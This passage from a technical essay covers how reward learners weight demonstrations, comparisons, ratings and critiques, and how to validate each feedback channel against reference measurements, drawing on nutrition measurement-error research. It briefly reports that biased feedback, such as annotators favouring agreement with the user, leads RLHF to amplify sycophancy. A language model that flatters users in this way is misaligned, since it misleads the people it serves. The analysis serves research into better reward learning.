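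The best response to the objection is probably to be more specific about the true reward. A developer can define it as the judgement that suitable people would reach with enough time and information, even if the annotator has no such number in mind. A channel's errors are then its departures from that judgement. The objection applies only where careful judges still contradict themselves, and no choice of weights will help with those questions.

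### The four profiles together

In the table, "likely" marks sharing that follows from the arguments above but that nobody has measured in the studies described here.

| Channel | Error and direction | Depends on | Shared source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Behaviour falls short of what the person wants | Skill, interface, time | Mostly specific to this channel | Driving study by Basu and colleagues |
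| Demonstrations | Distant outcomes seem less valuable than they are | Length of the task | Limited foresight; likely also affects comparisons and ratings | Argument and simulation |
| Comparisons | Longer answers win too often | Size of the gap | Liking for length; ratings show the same pattern | Experiment by Yang and colleagues; mixed results elsewhere |
| Comparisons | Answers that agree with the user win too often | Whether the prompt reveals a view | Liking for agreement; likely also affects ratings and critiques | Analysis by Sharma and colleagues |
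| Comparisons | Hidden faults go unpunished | Expertise, time, access | Limited view; likely affects every channel with the same judge | *Preferred, Not Safer* |
| Comparisons | Small, obvious improvements get too much weight | Whether judges report strength | Specific to this channel; ratings keep some of the strength | Proof and data from Whitfill and Slocum |
| Ratings | Scores bunch at the top, and raters use different ranges | Rater, quality of the answers | Mostly specific to this channel | Bansal and colleagues; Kharyal and colleagues |
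| Ratings | Standards change, in either direction | Earlier answers, workload, stress | Rater's state; likely also affects comparisons and critiques | Hypothesis of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk |
| Critiques | Silence looks like approval | Visibility of faults, effort needed to explain them | Limited view; likely also affects comparisons and ratings | Argument |
| Critiques | Praise is too frequent | Whether the critic wants to encourage | Wish to encourage; likely also affects ratings | Simulated robot study by Thomaz and Breazeal |
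| Critiques | The same behaviour earns praise early and blame later | Current policy | Changing expectations; likely also affects ratings | Experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues |

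## Start with weights based on noise, and see where they fail

Most reward learners weight a channel only by how noisy it is. They ignore the direction of its errors, the circumstances that make them larger, and the other channels that share them. Noise is a reasonable place to start because it is easier to measure than bias, and weights based on noise are optimal when noise is the only error. When there are other errors, the same formulas still produce weights that look exact, with no warning that anything is wrong.

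### Inverse-variance weights

Suppose two channels measure the true reward of an answer. Their measurements $M_1$ and $M_2$ have independent errors that average zero, with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$. A developer combines them as $w M_1 + (1-w) M_2$ and wants the $w$ that makes the result least noisy. The variance of the combination is

$$V(w) = w^2 v_1 + (1-w)^2 v_2,$$

and setting its derivative, $2wv_1 - 2(1-w)v_2$, to zero gives

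$$w = \frac{v_2}{v_1 + v_2} = \frac{1/v_1}{1/v_1 + 1/v_2}.$$

For any number of channels, each gets a weight proportional to one divided by its variance. Two channels with variances of 0.01 and 0.04 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their weighted average has a variance of 0.008. This is lower than the variance of either channel alone, so even a noisy channel is worth including.

Medical statisticians use these weights to combine the results of separate studies. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, explain that the weights suit studies that differ only through sampling error, meaning the luck of who happened to take part. For other cases, they describe each study's estimate as the sum of the true value, bias terms and sampling error. If channel $i$ has bias $b_i$ and weight $w_i$, the weighted average has a bias of $\sum_i w_i b_i$. The weights depend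 only on variances, so they do nothing to keep this sum small. In the example of the 1,000 ratings and 25 expert judgements, the ratings had a bias of 0.3 and the precision-weighted average had a bias of 0.293. Collecting more of the biased feedback increases its weight, so with 10,000 ratings the pooled bias would be 0.299.

Biases in opposite directions cancel only if their sizes match the weights, and weights based on noise would match them only by coincidence. Villner and Bottai discuss this kind of cancellation for randomised trials and observational studies, where one kind of study would have to overestimate and the other underestimate. The same condition applies when demonstrations by hurried support agents are probably too short and comparisons tend to favour long answers. With biases of +0.3 and −0.3 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a bias of 0.18 remains.

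Even the variance is easy to get wrong. Dividing by the number of labels assumes that the labels are independent, but annotators often work in teams with the same instructions, schedule and material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who make one judgement each. If judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, each group's labels carry $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$ times less information than 200 independent labels would, so the 1,000 judgements are worth about 48 independent ones. The value of 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the correlation among people who compare chatbot answers. Dividing by 48 instead of 1,000 corrects the estimate of the noise, but it does not remove any shift in the average judgement.

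### How β becomes a weight

Reward learners usually rely on the product formula and rarely average measurements directly. In that formula, the weight of a piece of feedback is how sharply its log-probability falls as the learner moves away from the best-fitting value. Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information. For a direct measurement of the reward difference $d$ between two answers, with normally distributed noise of variance $v$, the information is $1/v$, which is the inverse-variance weight again. For one comparison under the Bradley–Terry model it is

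$$I(d) = \beta^2\, p\,(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(\beta d).$$

When the two answers are almost equally good, $p$ is close to one half, and the comparison counts as much as a direct measurement with variance $4/\beta^2$. This variance is 4 at $\beta = 1$ and 1 at $\beta = 2$, so doubling $\beta$ quadruples the weight.

The relation is less simple when one answer is clearly better. If the answers differ by one unit, the information in a comparison is 0.20 at $\beta = 1$, 0.41 at $\beta = 3$ and only 0.005 at $\beta = 10$. It drops at high $\beta$ because a judge who picks the better answer every time shows which one is better but almost nothing about how much better it is.

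The coefficient $\beta$ also sets the scale of the differences the learner infers, so lowering it both weakens a channel and enlarges the differences it implies. This is a problem when the learner combines comparisons with ratings or demonstrations, because all the channels must fit one scale.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work usually left out $\beta$, which amounts to setting it to 1, or chose one value for every type of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, still describe a fixed constant as typical, and point out that it treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still applies the underlying model to demonstrations,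 comparisons and emergency stops. Other researchers estimate reliability from the feedback itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) fits a varying rationality scale together with the reward by maximum likelihood, although the joint problem is non-convex, which makes the best solution harder to find.

### Fitting β on tasks with a known reward

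Ghosal and colleagues asked whether measuring $\beta$ separately for each channel would improve the learned reward. Their method needs a calibration phase in which the person pursues a reward that the researchers have chosen. Since the reward is known, the only unknown in the Boltzmann formula is $\beta$, and the researchers pick the value that makes the person's choices most probable:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_{i} \log P(c_i \mid r_{\text{known}}, \mathcal{C}_i, \beta)$$

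They tested this in a grid of ten by ten coloured squares, where the reward gave each of four colours a value. A simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four calibration rewards. The learner then received five pieces of feedback on a new reward, which it had to infer using the fitted $\beta$. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, fitting recovered $\beta$ with an average error of about 0.05. The learner's policies did about as well as if it had known the true $\beta$ and, when the feedback was very noisy, much better than if it had assumed $\beta = 1$.

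**Overestimating β** did far more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options that differ by one unit of reward. Under the true reward, this choice has a probability of 0.27 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.000045 at $\beta = 10$. Under a reward that makes the two options equal, it has a probability of 0.5 at either value. At $\beta = 10$ that is about 11,000 times the probability under the true reward, so a learner that assumes this value treats one mistake as overwhelming evidence against the true reward. At $\beta = 1$ the ratio is less than 2, and a few correct choices make up for it. More generally, Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a suboptimal choice, the probability of the feedback under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises.

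A value that is too low makes the learner cautious. If the person never makes mistakes, their choices still favor rewards that rank the chosen options first, but the learner needs more choices to become confident. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a developer without a good estimate should err on the low side.

This advice needs some care when there are several channels. In their experiments, underestimating $\beta$ hardly affected the trained agent's behaviour but increased the error in the reward values, which matter once another channel has to agree with them. In another experiment, the learner could choose which type of feedback to request, and the simulated person was very reliable at comparisons ($\beta = 10$), less so at emergency stops ($\beta = 1$) and poor at demonstrations ($\beta = 0.1$). Using a default of 1 underestimated the reliability of comparisons, and choosing the questions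 with the correct values made a large difference. Even when all the channels share the same $\beta$, the most informative one depends on its value. Demonstrations were most informative when $\beta$ was high, because each one is a choice among a great many alternatives. When $\beta$ was low, comparisons were more informative, because researchers can select two options whose order matters and leave out the many uninformative ones.

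Ghosal and colleagues also simulated three kinds of people with systematic biases. Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards. "Extremal" people judged an experience mainly by its most intense moment. Optimistic people overestimated the probability of good outcomes. All three followed the Boltzmann model but misjudged what their actions were worth.

A fitted $\beta$ worked better than the default for learning from demonstrations by short-sighted and extremal people. When a simulated person had both biases, regret (the share of the achievable improvement over a random policy that the agent missed) was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with a fitted value and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. The gap between fitting $\beta$ and knowing the exact biases was often much larger than in this example. Fitting also helped with comparisons made by short-sighted people, but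 made little difference when learning from emergency stops.

Fitting can produce these gains without removing the bias, because it makes the learner rely less on misleading demonstrations. *Human irrationality* (2021) indicates how much there was to gain. Wrongly assuming a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 10$ reduced the learner's performance by far more than performance differed between irrationalities when the learner had the correct model. Much of the harm from a biased person comes from the learner's excessive confidence in the demonstrations, which adjusting a single number can reduce.

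Fitting did not help with optimistic people. Suppose a path along a cliff saves 2 units of time but carries a 10 per cent chance of a fall, which is as bad as losing 50 units. The expected loss is 5, so a well-informed person takes the long way round. An optimist who puts the chance at 1 per cent expects to lose only 0.5 and takes the cliff path. A learner that assumes the optimist's beliefs are correct infers that a fall is less bad than losing 20 units. Lowering $\beta$ misrepresents the optimist as somebody who often slips up at random, when they take the cliff path nearly every time.

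Ghosal and colleagues traced the failure to several causes. For an optimist, the best-fitting $\beta$ varied widely from one reward to another, so a value from the calibration tasks did not carry over to new ones. For short-sighted people, $\beta$ stayed nearly constant. When optimism was strong, the Boltzmann model also described the behaviour about equally badly under every candidate reward, so the learner could not identify the true one.

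A good fit does not guarantee that the learner infers the right reward either. For extremely short-sighted people, the fitted $\beta$ was stable and the model matched their behaviour closely, yet the learner did worse than one that knew about the bias. Many different rewards explained the behaviour equally well. A developer who checks only whether the fitted model predicts people's choices would miss this problem.

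In the study with human participants, seven people aged 21 to 58 gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The demonstrations were deliberately hard. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and saw how long each path had spent on each colour. Ghosal and colleagues fitted $\beta$ on four rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and more clearly when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly anyway. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these p-values probably overstate the evidence.

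The participants could also see the value of every colour. They made errors of execution, such as sliding past a square, and the task left little room for biases such as a preference for long answers or flattery. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration requires getting a person to adopt a given reward function, which may be difficult outside such tasks. It is harder still for chatbot answers, because a developer who already had a numerical reward for good writing would not need to learn one. The experiment is good evidence that channels differ in noise and that measuring the difference is useful, but it provides much less evidence about biased judgement.

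### Weights from the learner's own uncertainty

Calibration is unnecessary if the reward models can estimate their own reliability. Metz and colleagues tried such a method in 2025. They simulated six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of an attempt, descriptions that assigned a value to a group of similar situations, and preferences between two such descriptions. Their ten test environments included simulated walking robots, a robot arm and driving on a motorway. They generated 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type in each environment and trained a separate reward model on each set.

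They first combined the six models by averaging their predictions. They then tried a weighted average that gave less weight to more uncertain models, estimating each model's uncertainty from the spread of predictions within an ensemble. This resembles inverse-variance weighting, with weights that can change from one situation to the next. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the combination matched the best single type of feedback and clearly beat the average type. In Walker2d, another two-legged robot, it performed at or below the average of the single types.

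Metz and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimates may have been poorly calibrated. In preliminary experiments, selected combinations did better than all six feedback types together. A more basic limitation is that the spread within an ensemble shows only how much the predictions would change with a slightly different model. If every annotator favours long answers, all the members of the ensemble learn to favour them, their predictions agree, and the channel gets a high weight.

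Their other results also suggest that noise is a poor guide to a channel's value. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agent, especially with corrections, possibly because it stopped the reward model from fitting tiny differences between similar attempts. A close match between the learned and true rewards did not reliably produce a good agent. In Humanoid, a simulated human body, agents performed almost as well as the expert even though their reward models, particularly the one trained on demonstrations, correlated only weakly with the true reward. A developer should therefore judge weights by the policy they produce as well as by the accuracy of the reward model.

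### A separate likelihood for every channel

MAVRL, the 2026 method of Baur and colleagues, is a more complete version of noise-based weighting. It uses a single neural network to estimate the reward of every action in every situation, along with the uncertainty of each estimate, whereas Metz and colleagues had to combine separate reward models afterwards. A separate formula for each type of feedback gives the probability of that feedback given the reward.

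Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. The method treats a demonstration as a Boltzmann choice at each step, based on the long-run values of the available actions. Ratings follow the interval model with learnable boundaries. The supervisor becomes more likely to make an emergency stop as the losses from poor actions add up. In training, the method samples possible rewards from the network's current estimate, calculates how probable the feedback would be under them, and adjusts the network to raise the total log-probability. Further terms keep the uncertainty reasonable and make the rewards consistent with the long-run values.

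Baur and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that nobody has to choose weights by hand. With one demonstration and 25 comparisons, they note, any fixed ratio between the two would be arbitrary. In their method, each channel's influence follows from the data and from noise parameters such as $\beta$, which a developer can set or estimate. But the form of their objective also sets weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately. Taken literally, it averages the log-probability within each channel and then adds up the channels, so 64 comparisons together count as much as one typical comparison. The product formula would give them 64 times as much weight. A demonstration contributes a term for every step.

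The method outperformed averaging separate reward models. Besides the large gains on the cliff grid and the moon landing, it scored 95.3 on a grid with traps, compared with 47.3 for averaging, and 100 on a grid with few rewards, compared with 94.1. It also matched or exceeded a standard technique for Bayesian inference in about a thirtieth of the computing time.

But adding channels sometimes lowered the score. On the moon landing, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, while all four types together scored 93.5. In a fairer test, Baur and colleagues gave every combination the same total amount of feedback. With 64 pieces, comparisons alone scored 70.0 on the grid with few rewards and 74.5 on the grid with traps, while all four types together scored 52.9 and 46.3. Even when its errors are purely random, a channel that adds little information can lower the score if it takes up part of a fixed feedback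 budget.

Baur and colleagues then gave the learner wrong assumptions about the feedback, first for one channel at a time and then for all four. The table shows how much of its original performance the learner kept when it used every channel.

| Damaged channel | Simulated feedback | Learner's assumption | Cliff grid | Few rewards | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 5$ | 90% | 90% | 96% |
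| Demonstrations | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 10$ | 38% | 50% | 77% |
| Ratings | Added noise, standard deviation 2 | No added noise | 100% | 100% | 105% |
| Stops | Supervisor rarely intervenes | Supervisor intervenes readily | 100% | 90% | 105% |
| All four | All of the above | All of the above | 43% | 50% | 56% |

The other channels protected the learner well when the comparisons were bad. On the grid with few rewards, the same damage cut the score of a learner that had only comparisons from 80 to 20. Demonstrations were the exception. On the first two grids, damaging them alone did about as much harm as damaging everything. The percentages are rough, since each comes from ten runs and the scores with damaged demonstrations have standard errors of 9 to 17 points.

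The type of damage explains much of this pattern. At $\beta = 0.01$, an option that is better by one unit wins 50.25 per cent of the time, so the damaged comparisons were practically coin tosses. Their errors favour no particular direction and largely cancel over 64 comparisons. Each grid had only one demonstration. At $\beta = 0.1$ it was close to a random walk, but the learner treated it as the path of a near-perfect expert, so each step counted as strong evidence, and there was no second demonstration to offset it. This is the harm from overestimating $\beta$ that Ghosal and colleagues described.

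The test mainly changed noise levels. The only error close to a bias was in the stops, where the simulated supervisor was consistently more lenient than the learner assumed. If the comparisons had favoured one kind of bad behaviour, all 64 would have pushed the reward the same way, and the result of 90 per cent or more might not have held.

The test also did not examine the assumption that the channels are independent given the reward. If ratings and comparisons shared a bias toward long answers, the learner's uncertainty would shrink as its error grew.

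### A preference for length that no β can correct

A small example shows what happens when the bias is in the judgement itself. Annotators compare a short answer and a long answer to the same question. The short one is correct and better by 1 unit of reward. But annotators like length, and they judge the long answer as if it were 1.5 units better than it is. To them, it leads by half a unit:

$$P(\text{long} \succ \text{short}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[-1 + 1.5]\big) = \sigma(0.5\,\beta)$$

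At $\beta = 1$, the annotators choose the long answer 62 per cent of the time. A learner that leaves length out of its model and assumes a coefficient of $\hat\beta$ infers from this percentage that the long answer is better by $0.5/\hat\beta$. This inferred lead is 0.05 at $\hat\beta = 10$, 0.5 at $\hat\beta = 1$ and 5 at $\hat\beta = 0.1$. It is positive for every positive $\hat\beta$, so no positive setting restores the right order. At $\hat\beta = 0$ the learner ignores the comparisons. A negative value would correct the order here, but it would also reverse the order of equal-length answers, which the annotators judge correctly 73 per cent of the time.

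More feedback makes things worse. The short answer is ahead 38 per cent of the time after one comparison, but it wins the majority less than 1 per cent of the time after 100. More reliable annotators with the same preference don't help either. They choose the long answer 82 per cent of the time if their true $\beta$ is 3, and 99 per cent of the time if it is 10. Noise-based weights would give them more weight because they are more consistent.

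Calibration can hide the problem. Suppose the developer has pairs in which the better answer is known to lead by 1 unit, and annotators again give the longer answer a bonus of 1.5. The pairs are split equally among three groups. Annotators pick the better answer in 73 per cent of pairs where the two are equally long, 92 per cent where the better one is longer, and 38 per cent where it is shorter, or 68 per cent overall. The best single coefficient is then 0.74, which looks like a fairly reliable channel with some noise. Using it on the original pair raises the long answer's false lead from 0.5 to 0.67. The developer would have to check the three groups separately to notice the error.

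The whole bonus ends up in the learned reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a formula for the shift in a fitted reward difference when a consistent influence changes the probability of a choice from $p_0$ to $\bar p$:

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{\bar p}{1 - \bar p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Without the preference for length, annotators would choose the long answer 27 per cent of the time. Moving from 27 to 62 per cent shifts the fitted difference by 1.5, which is exactly the bonus. Much smaller shifts can also matter once a developer trains a language model on the reward. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and under the ideal solution a shift of $\Delta r$ in the reward difference multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $\exp(\Delta r / \text{penalty strength})$. A shift from 50 to 53 per cent changes the fitted difference by only 0.12,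 but with a penalty strength of 0.1 it more than triples the odds. These numbers are illustrative, and real training does not reach the ideal solution exactly.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about answers that agree with the user. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the direction of the shift depends only on the direction of the annotators' systematic preference, not on noise.

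In general, how badly a bias distorts the inferred reward depends on its form. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it is possible to construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, which makes improving that model worthwhile. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers learners that misunderstand which options the person had. If a shopper could not assess the cheaper of two products, a learner that does not know this may conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the feedback looks like the worst possible choice under the true reward, and the learner moves towards the opposite of what the person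 wants. Other misunderstandings about the options do much less harm.

Adding data from another channel can sometimes correct the error. Suppose the developer has 1,000 of these biased comparisons and 25 expert judgements of the difference between the two answers, each unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. At $\hat\beta = 1$, the joint maximum-likelihood estimate still puts the long answer ahead, by 0.36. The sign of the estimate depends on the gradient of the joint log-likelihood at zero difference. The expert judgements contribute 25 towards the short answer, and the comparisons contribute $1000\,\hat\beta\,(0.622 - 0.5) = 122\,\hat\beta$ towards the long one, so the short answer comes out ahead only if $\hat\beta$ is below about 0.2.

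So a developer could get the right order by setting $\hat\beta$ to 0.15. But the learner would then overstate the differences between other answers for which it has only comparisons. Two answers of equal length that really differ by 1 unit would seem to differ by almost 7. And if the developer collected 10,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, the threshold for getting the right order would fall to 0.02, even though the annotators were just as reliable. The right value depends on the size of the bias and the amount of data, which $\beta$ is not supposed to measure. The developer cannot detect the bias from the comparisons, since the long answer would also win 62 per cent of the time if it really were better by half a unit.

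## Choose a reference measurement and draw a validation sample

To find a channel's bias, a developer needs a reference measurement, which is a second measurement of some of the same answers, made in a way that avoids the channel's errors. The answers with both measurements form the validation sample, which is usually small because good reference measurements are expensive. Shaw (2018) describes the same constraint in epidemiology, where the most accurate methods are impractical in a large study, so researchers use them on a subset of the participants or in a separate validation study.

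### What can stand in for the true reward

Nobody can observe the true reward, so every reference measurement is a substitute for it. The main candidates are a task with a known goal, an outcome that the developer can check, and the judgement of an expert who has enough time and the right tools.

**Known goals.** When researchers choose the goal and ask a person to pursue it, as Ghosal and colleagues did with their coloured squares, any departure from the best behaviour is an error. Nutrition researchers similarly control what people eat in feeding studies. The National Cancer Institute gives the example of sugars in urine, which researchers can use to estimate sugar intake once a feeding study has established how the two are related. For written answers, a developer can plant a mistake in a copy of a sound answer and ask annotators to compare the two.

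Assigning people a known goal reveals their slips and oversights, but not their mistaken preferences, because the goal isn't their own. Planted mistakes show only whether annotators notice that kind of mistake, and a language model's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Building the test items can also introduce unintended differences between them. In the lawyers' study, the documents written to be better were nearly always longer.

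**Checkable outcomes** include whether a program passes hidden tests, whether a calculation gives the right number, and whether a customer's problem goes away without a second complaint. They do not depend on an annotator's taste, but they cover only part of what people want. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable, so an annotator who prefers a clear program with one small bug has not necessarily made an error.

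Many tasks have no checkable outcome, and nutrition research has the same gap. The National Cancer Institute's *Evaluating the Measurement Error Structure of Self-Report Dietary Assessment Instruments* lists only four quantities that researchers can recover from the body without systematic bias: energy, protein, potassium and sodium. Nobody knows how far the findings for these four apply to the rest of the diet. Similarly, a preference for length that a developer measures on mathematics answers may be larger or smaller on condolence letters.

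Outcomes and feedback also tend to have different scales, such as pass/fail and a rating out of 10, so a developer can't measure the error by subtracting one from the other. The developer can instead collect pairs of answers in which exactly one passes, and count how often annotators prefer the one that fails. If they make this mistake much more often when the failing answer is longer, length is probably misleading them.

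**Expert judgement.** The most widely applicable reference is the judgement of an expert who can spend an hour on an answer, look up its sources and run its code. It also comes closest to the true reward, defined earlier as a careful and well-informed judgement. But experts have tastes too. The practising lawyers preferred weaker documents when these were longer. Experts may also care about things that the product's users do not.

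The conditions under which an expert judges matter as much as the expert's qualifications, and the error profile shows which conditions to change. If annotators overlook invented sources, the expert should check every source. If they reward agreement with the user, the expert should see the prompt without the user's opinion. If they favour longer answers, an editor can bring the answers to the same length before the expert compares them, although the editing may also change their quality. An AI judge trained on ordinary human verdicts is a doubtful reference, because it may have learned the same preferences.

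### Errors that the reference shares with the channel

Suppose a channel gives a score $M$ and the reference gives a score $T$ to the same answer:

$$M = R + b_M + e_M, \qquad T = R + b_T + e_T$$

The shifts are $b_M$ and $b_T$, and the random errors are $e_M$ and $e_T$. Over many answers, the average of $M - T$ approaches $b_M - b_T$. If the ratings are 0.3 too high and the experts' scores are 0.2 too high, the developer measures a bias of 0.1.

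A reference that is right on average across the whole sample can still be inadequate. The National Cancer Institute requires a reference measurement to be unbiased for each individual, which is stricter than being unbiased for a population. Suppose half the answers are long, and annotators score long answers 0.5 too high and short ones 0.5 too low. Experts err in the same directions, but by 0.4. Both groups' overall averages are exactly right. But the experts' scores differ from the annotators' by only 0.1 at each length, so a developer who uses the experts as the reference would detect only a fifth of the annotators' bias toward long answers.

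Shared errors also make a channel look more informative than it is. To correct ratings, an analyst often needs to know how much better an answer is likely to be when its rating is one point higher. The estimate comes from a regression of the reference on the rating. If the errors are independent of the true reward, the slope is

$$\frac{\text{cov}(T, M)}{\text{var}(M)} = \frac{\text{var}(R) + \text{cov}(e_T, e_M)}{\text{var}(R) + \text{var}(e_M)}.$$

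When the errors are independent, this slope is the attenuation factor, which is 0.5 if $R$ and $e_M$ both have variance 1. If the errors have a covariance of 0.6, the slope rises to 0.8, and the analyst corrects far too little.

The variance of $e_T$ does not appear in the formula, so a noisy reference can still give the right slope in a large enough sample, provided its noise is unrelated to the channel's. An inconsistent expert whose errors are unrelated to the annotators' is a better reference than a consistent one who shares their tastes. Nutrition researchers learned how much this matters when they got a reference that did not rely on self-reported diet.

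### What the OPEN study found about diet recalls

Large diet studies often use a food frequency questionnaire, on which people report how often they ate each food on a list over several months or a year. Researchers commonly checked it against a 24-hour recall, in which people report everything they ate the previous day. The recall seemed a reasonable reference because it is more detailed and relies less on memory.

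The Observing Protein and Energy Nutrition (OPEN) study tested this assumption on 484 healthy volunteers in Maryland between September 1999 and March 2000. The volunteers completed a questionnaire and recalls, and gave two measurements that did not depend on their memory or honesty. For energy, they drank doubly labelled water, which contains rare heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The body loses the hydrogen as water but loses the oxygen as both water and carbon dioxide, so researchers can use the difference between the two rates of loss to calculate how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and from that how much energy they use. If the person's weight is stable, they eat about as much energy as they use. For protein, the researchers measured nitrogen in urine, because protein contains nitrogen and most of that nitrogen leaves the body in urine.

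*Structure of dietary measurement error* (Kipnis, Subar and colleagues, 2003) reported severe attenuation in the questionnaire. If a high intake of protein or energy doubled the risk of a disease, a study based on the questionnaire would find a relative risk of 1.1 or less. Attenuation acts on the logarithm of the relative risk, so the attenuation factor is at most $\log 1.1 / \log 2 = 0.14$. Measuring protein relative to total energy raised the apparent relative risk to about 1.3, which corresponds to a factor of 0.38.

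Researchers who had only the recall as a reference would have missed much of this problem. Kipnis and colleagues found that, for protein relative to energy, the recall could understate the true attenuation by up to 60 per cent. An analyst relying on it would then correct too little. If the recall gave an attenuation factor of 0.6 when the true factor was 0.38, for example, the analyst would correct a relative risk of 1.3 to about 1.55 instead of 2.

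The reason is that people who misreport on one form tend to misreport on the other, so their individual shifts are correlated. *Empirical evidence of correlated biases in dietary assessment*, an earlier study of 160 women in Cambridge, had already suggested this. It used biomarkers (substances in the body that reflect diet) to compare several error models, and the one with correlated individual shifts fit best. Under that model, attenuation was 51 per cent greater than the standard approach implied. A study would therefore need to be 2.3 times as large, because the required sample grows with the square of the attenuation ($1.51^2 \approx 2.3$).

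The recall was the less biased of the two instruments. In the biomarker studies that the National Cancer Institute summarises, people under-reported their energy intake by 6 to 26 per cent in recalls and by 24 to 33 per cent in questionnaires. But both instruments erred in the same direction, so a developer should not choose a reference merely because it is more accurate than the channel.

Freedman (2014) later pooled five biomarker studies in *Pooled results from 5 validation studies of dietary self-report instruments* and reported that body mass index strongly predicted under-reporting of energy and protein. In *Evaluation of the 24-Hour Recall as a Reference Instrument*, Freedman, Commins and colleagues (2017) examined the effect of using the recall instead of biomarkers to evaluate the questionnaire. The recall made the questionnaire's attenuation factors look much too favourable for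 energy and sodium, somewhat less so for protein and potassium, and barely so for nutrients relative to energy. It also made the questionnaire's correlation with true intake look much too high for every nutrient studied.

Their most useful result for reward learning is that corrections based on the recall did not capture how misreporting depended on body mass. This is probably because heavier people under-reported on both forms, so the difference between the forms had little to do with weight. Answer length could cause the same problem in feedback. If annotators and experts both give long answers extra credit, the difference between their scores will hardly vary with length, and a developer who plots that difference against length will conclude that length is harmless.

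Newer versions of the instruments, including online ones, have not solved the problem. Biomarker tests on 2,848 people, published in 2022, gave average attenuation factors for energy of 0.07 for one questionnaire, 0.07 for one recall and 0.19 for one food record kept during the day. At 0.07, a true relative risk of 2 looks like 1.05. For nutrients relative to energy, the questionnaire's factor was 0.37 and the single recall's was 0.17, so the recall, which had long served as the reference, was worse than the questionnaire, at least when people completed it only once. The National Cancer Institute's summary says that reported energy and sodium may be too inaccurate to correct at all. A developer should be prepared to learn from a validation sample that a feedback channel may also be too inaccurate to correct.

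The arithmetic of shared errors applies directly to reward learning, but we can't use diet studies to estimate how strongly the errors of annotators and experts are correlated. The lawyers' preference for length is a reason to suspect some correlation.

### The case for an imperfect reference

Developers have no perfect reference for most of what chatbots write. In *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an "Alloyed Gold Standard"*, Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott (1997) defended the use of imperfect references in epidemiology. A "gold standard" is a measurement that researchers treat as the truth, and an alloyed one contains errors of its own. They proved that regression calibration has no bias with an alloyed standard if the standard's errors are uncorrelated with those of the ordinary measurement.

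They also looked at real data on physical activity, vitamins A and E, and two types of fat. The correlations between the errors tended to be small. Even where they were moderate, correcting for errors in both measurements gave relative risks similar to those from treating the reference as the truth.

This result may differ from OPEN's because OPEN measured energy and protein, and people may misreport how much they eat in total more consistently than they misreport vitamin E. Spiegelman and colleagues also estimated the correlation using a third measurement, whose errors they assumed were unrelated to those of the other two, whereas OPEN used biomarkers for which there is good physiological reason to make that assumption. Spiegelman and colleagues' technique can also estimate how far an expert reference shares the annotators' errors, if a suitable third measurement is available.

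Freedman and colleagues give a more mixed defence of the recall. When a disease model contained energy and at least one nutrient, corrections based on the recall reduced the predicted bias for the nutrients on average, but not for energy. An imperfect reference can therefore improve one estimate in a model without improving another.

For a simple shift, correcting ratings against an imperfect reference is worthwhile when the reference has a smaller bias than the channel in absolute terms, even if the two biases are related. Subtracting the measured bias, $b_M - b_T$, from the ratings leaves them with the reference's bias, $b_T$. Suppose the ratings are 0.3 too high. If the experts providing the reference are 0.1 too high, the corrected ratings will also be 0.1 too high, which is an improvement. If the experts are 0.4 too low, the corrected ratings will be 0.4 too low, which is worse than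 leaving them uncorrected.

The developer can't observe $b_T$, but can work out how large it would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a new policy leads the old one by 0.35 in the ratings, and in the validation sample the ratings favour the new policy by 0.2 more than experts do. The corrected lead is then 0.15, so the new policy is better unless the experts also overrate it, relative to the old one, by at least 0.15. An error that large may seem unlikely if the experts checked the facts and didn't know which policy wrote each answer, but more plausible if they shared the annotators' liking for a fluent style.

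*Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* reports that nutrition researchers have recommended this kind of sensitivity analysis because some assumptions behind calibration are difficult or impossible to test. The calculation takes a few minutes. A developer who reports an expert-corrected result without it is asking readers to assume that $b_T$ is zero.

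### Which answers to include

**Internal or external samples.** A validation sample can come from the developer's own data (internal) or from elsewhere, such as a public benchmark with expert labels (external). The National Cancer Institute considers internal samples more reliable because external ones have to be transportable, meaning that their errors must behave the same way in the main data.

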